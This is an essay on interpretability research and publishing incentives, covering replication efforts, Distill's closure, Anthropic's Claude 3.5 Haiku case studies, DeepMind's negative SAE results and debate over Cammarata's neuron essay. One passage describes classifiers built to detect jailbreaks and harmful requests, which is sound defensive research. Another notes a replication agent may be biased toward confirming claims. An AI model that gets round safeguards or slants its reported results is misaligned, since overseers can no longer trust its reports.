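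*Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* announced the Second Look Fellowship, which ran in summer 2026 at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. The fellows found that published code was often incomplete or used different settings from the paper. Some of their most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's findings about how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5. Writing up a replication sometimes took longer than the programming. The fellowship covers AI safety in general, so its results do not measure how reliable interpretability papers are.

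AI systems may be able to do more of the work of reproducing results. In one test, the creators of *Mechanist* gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers on model mechanisms, without the papers or their code, and asked it to design and run its own experiments. This is harder than rerunning code, because the system can't copy mistakes from the original work. Three human experts scored how well it used data, designed experiments, carried them out and analysed the results. Its average scores in these four areas ranged from 83.3% to 92.2%, and it beat Claude Code, a general programming agent, in each.

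These scores measure the quality of the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims replicated. A system told what to find may also be biased toward finding it. The scoring rules guard against this by checking for fabricated results and proper controls, but they also give marks for a conclusion that agrees with the original paper or plausibly explains any difference. A sound replication that contradicts a paper for no obvious reason could therefore lose marks.

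### What does a replicator gain?

In the forum discussion *Where are the AI safety replications*, one of the researchers who had rescored published circuits under different definitions of faithfulness said that, in their experience, rerunning released code is usually easy. Rewriting the experiment from scratch is much more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices, they said, but it is slow and "often not very much rewarded". They did it mainly because it helped them build a software library. Another participant had repeated a well-known finetuning experiment with part of the data removed, got the same result, and reported it only in a Twitter comment.

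Lan and colleagues agree that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige and does little for a career. They want their platform to give each user a public record of reviews and replications, much as GitHub displays a programmer's contributions. The record would help a student only if hiring committees learned to value it. Second Look Research offers students another way to start, since a trusted undergraduate can manage rerunning a tested experiment on a new model, though this is unlikely to lead to a full paper.

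Researchers who replicate a study can earn ordinary academic credit when they find something new, as Stander and colleagues did. Those who only confirm the result have less to offer a reviewer looking for novelty.

This can make the published record misleading. Suppose researchers check 20 papers and 5 fail. If all 5 failures are published but only 3 of the 15 confirmations are, readers will see a failure rate of 63% instead of 25%. Second Look Research plans to post a notice on its website even when a rerun finds nothing unexpected, which would supply some of the missing confirmations.

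## What did researchers outside academic publishing do differently?

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes mainly on its own website, and researchers at other companies often post results on blogs and forums. If conferences push academics towards new methods and quick experiments, work published elsewhere should contain more long case studies, more small or negative results, and fewer variations on existing techniques.

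The comparison is rough because companies differ from universities in other ways. They have far more computing power, products to sell and investors to impress, and their researchers can study the internals of private models. Company researchers also still submit some papers to conferences.

### Why Distill closed

The online journal Distill tried to change academic rewards directly. Its founders thought that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles were scarce because universities didn't treat them as real publications. If a peer-reviewed journal accepted such work, authors could get ordinary academic credit for it.

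Distill (2018) reported that the journal had over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper a little more than a year after its formal launch. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors acknowledged that a small journal can reach a high average more easily.

In July 2021 Distill's editors began a one-year break that became permanent. "After four years, we no longer believe this theory of impact," they wrote in an editorial that Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata helped to draft (Distill, 2021). In their view, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in a journal didn't persuade conservative ones. The editors also thought the main obstacle was the effort required. A Distill article needed both scientific and design skills, which few people combine, and volunteer editors spent more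 than 50 hours improving some of the early ones.

So much help created conflicts for editors, who had to accept or reject papers by authors they had coached. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but compromised the editors' independence. Critics complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors, so it avoided publishing several that the editors thought readers would value. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became nearly as slow as at an ordinary journal.

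This experience counts against the idea that academic credit alone would produce more explanatory work. But it is an imperfect test, because the journal's editors said it never changed what conservative institutions rewarded. The effects of effort and rewards are also hard to separate. If an article takes three times as much work as a normal paper but counts as one publication, either the extra work or the lack of extra credit could discourage its author.

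The editors expected most researchers to publish their own work in future, after informal review by colleagues. They thought this was usually faster and more constructive than journal review. But authors who pick their own reviewers can avoid the harshest ones, and the editors themselves credited journals with making rival groups engage with each other's criticism.

### Results too small for a paper

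In 2023, Olah's team at Anthropic began posting *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes. Some cover work that may later become a paper, and others cover minor points the team never expects to write up. The team asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. The series included the experiment in which suspicion of harm lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy.

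Google DeepMind's interpretability team copied the format. Its first progress update included replications, small investigations and negative results that did not yet meet the team's standard for a paper. In a collection like this, a replication that merely confirms a result needs only a few paragraphs.

The disadvantage is that readers must decide for themselves how much to trust each note. People at a lab meeting know how careful the speaker usually is and can ask questions. A student reading the note at another institution has neither advantage and may cite a preliminary result as though it were established.

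### Ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) contains Anthropic's longest case studies. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a *transcoder* with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that imitates a model's MLP blocks. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly every active feature contributed to later features and to the prediction. They then drew the strongest links as a graph and grouped related features by hand.

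In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas came between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggested that the model identified the state first. To check, they changed the activations in Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

In another case, Haiku had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers expected the model to improvise until it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

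The researchers acknowledged that they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not typical. Their graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to one word rather than another, which was an important part of the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small.

The Anthropic study is much broader than a typical conference case study and concerns a far more capable model, but its account of any one behaviour is not always deeper. Each graph explains a single prompt, while Wang and colleagues tried to find a rule for a whole family of sentences.

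Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because the company keeps the model's weights private. Two months after publishing the experiments, Anthropic released software that draws similar graphs for open models, so others can at least test the method.

### The same negative result in two formats

Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs also appeared in March 2025, in a forum post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests from users, a task that people would want done anyway. Their prompts included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one to count the words in a harmful instruction.

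The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a classifier that read only a few SAE features to perform better on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B instead generalized better than the SAE features, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones.

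Smith and colleagues worried that this was unfair to the SAEs, which their team had trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the original SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored lower than probes on the real activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that mattered mostly on new prompts.

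SAEs did help to clean the data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison. This probably also helped the linear probe, which could have learned the same shortcuts.

They were unsure how far to generalise. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might perform worse than a linear probe. They said this result alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had been disappointed with SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge.

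One of those groups was Kantamneni and colleagues, whose paper on SAE probes appeared at ICML in 2025. The two studies are unusually comparable because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both and the main question was almost the same. The conference paper covers 113 datasets instead of one task, so it gives much better evidence about probing in general.

The forum post has more about what didn't matter. For example, retraining the SAEs from scratch worked about as well as adjusting the old ones, and resetting some of their features first made no clear difference. Someone who plans to train SAEs on conversations could save weeks by knowing this, but it would be hard to build a conference paper around it. The post is also less polished, with a "TODO" note where a cross-reference should be.

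Smith and colleagues warn that averaging interpretability scores over all of an SAE's features, as researchers often do, can mislead. Suppose that 9,900 features each respond to one rare pair of words and are easy to describe, while 100 unreadable features are active on every token. If readable features score 1 and unreadable ones 0, the average is 0.99. But if each readable feature is active on one token in 100,000, weighting the scores by activity gives about 0.001. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both the unweighted and weighted averages.

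In the same post, the team gave SAEs lower priority but also described another variant, with an extra penalty on features that are active too often. Conference deadlines are therefore not the only reason people keep adjusting SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues published both a forum post and an academic paper. In the post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they complained that few researchers had compared SAEs rigorously with standard baselines. Academic reviewers had not prevented this gap, but they accepted the group's paper, which helped to fill it.

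### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the company's website in October 2026. The nearly 26,000-word essay re-examines evidence that he and Olah had presented in 2020. They had found neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to unrelated things, and had attributed this to superposition.

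Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things together.

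This is a better test than reinterpreting old pictures, because the two explanations predict different results. The test still depends on someone judging which things are related. For example, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detected a V shape common to both. A reader who doesn't already accept the theory might find that connection too convenient.

He extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related functions. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the increase can't all be due to a better understanding of neurons. The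 90% figure also depends on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on how broadly a single function is defined.

Cammarata doubted that a single score was useful and removed it from a draft, but he put it back because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. Evidently, authors can face pressure to produce a score even when they don't submit to a conference.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay, according to Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. Specialists were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report by MIT Technology Review in which Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner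 workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall situation significantly.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because describing what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

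Potts's complaint was fair when he made it, since Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis and had not yet released the technical results on language models. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and compared neurons with random directions in the activations. This baseline matters because a generous judge might find "one main job" for almost any direction.

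They also tested how many neurons a model needs at once. In one Qwen model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

Others then checked parts of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 did the same thing for inputs with little in common, adding "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program named John the Ripper.

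In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) took 23 open models and repeated the test of how many neurons a model needs. At the same 2.9% rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many in total, because it has far more neurons. Larger models are cleaner by the percentage of neurons they need, but explaining one of their predictions means accounting for more neurons.

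Linda Linsefors (2026) offered a compromise on superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors argues that a model compresses features in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, but not in its MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and SAEs would still have compressed features to separate elsewhere.

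### What companies gain

Goodfire has a financial interest in convincing people that neural networks can be understood. In February 2026, Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* reported that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire also sells a research agent for $1,000 a month, which its technology chief discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

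None of this shows that Cammarata's conclusions are wrong or that money influenced them. He studies neurons in open models, which anyone can inspect, and Shone and Dunlap's results support part of his argument although they worked with a different company. But a business like Goodfire benefits from attention and optimism in ways a university group usually doesn't. The essay reached the press before its technical companion was ready, while the pseudonymous test of 23 models drew almost no attention.

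Companies also publish results that make their own products look worse. Some of the SAEs that performed worse than linear probes were ones Google DeepMind had released for other researchers. Outsiders can't tell how many similar results companies leave unpublished, or how many experiments academics abandon.

### Which differences can publication pressure explain?

Publication pressure is a good explanation for where researchers report small failures. Conferences accept negative results that are broad or surprising, as ICML did with the SAE probing paper, but they are much less likely to accept a report that an adjustment made no difference. Smith and colleagues said that their results weren't a good fit for a paper, and the informal format let them share those results without inventing a larger contribution.

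Freedom from conference page limits also helps explain the length of the Anthropic study. An academic group with ten case studies would have to squeeze them into about nine pages, put most of them in an appendix that reviewers may skip, or divide them among several papers. But few academic groups could have trained 30 million features on a commercial model, even with unlimited space. Prakash and colleagues' work on a large Llama model shows that academics can study such models in depth when the weights are available.

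The use of baselines varies within both companies and universities. The Google DeepMind team compared SAEs with a simple probe to decide which to use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues relied mainly on interventions in their case studies, which test whether an explanation is right but not whether a simpler method would have found it. Goodfire published its comparison with random directions in the companion paper, after readers had already praised or dismissed the essay. A conference reviewer might have asked for it earlier, though many accepted papers also lack such controls.

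Outside replication depends more on access than on publication. Researchers tested Goodfire's claims within six weeks of the first press reports because the models were open and the claims were famous. The contradiction over group composition took 20 months to resolve, but that work required a new explanation of the network as well as new measurements. Nobody can do either kind of work on Claude 3.5 Haiku without Anthropic's help. Even with Goodfire's results, nobody outside the large companies knows whether they apply to private models with unpublished designs, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out.

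Researchers in both settings used earlier work unevenly. Smith and colleagues compared their results in detail with those of three other groups, including one that had found a small advantage for SAEs. Cammarata revived an idea from a neglected subsection of a paper he co-wrote in 2021. The subsection described neurons that grow by adding related meanings. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

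For six years nobody publicly corrected the car-and-dog circuit example, which had introduced superposition to much of the field. An academic would have had little to gain from rechecking one old example, but company researchers who didn't need papers didn't recheck it either. They had accepted the theory and moved on to building tools for it. By Cammarata's account, it took him many months of studying neurons and circuits to change his mind.
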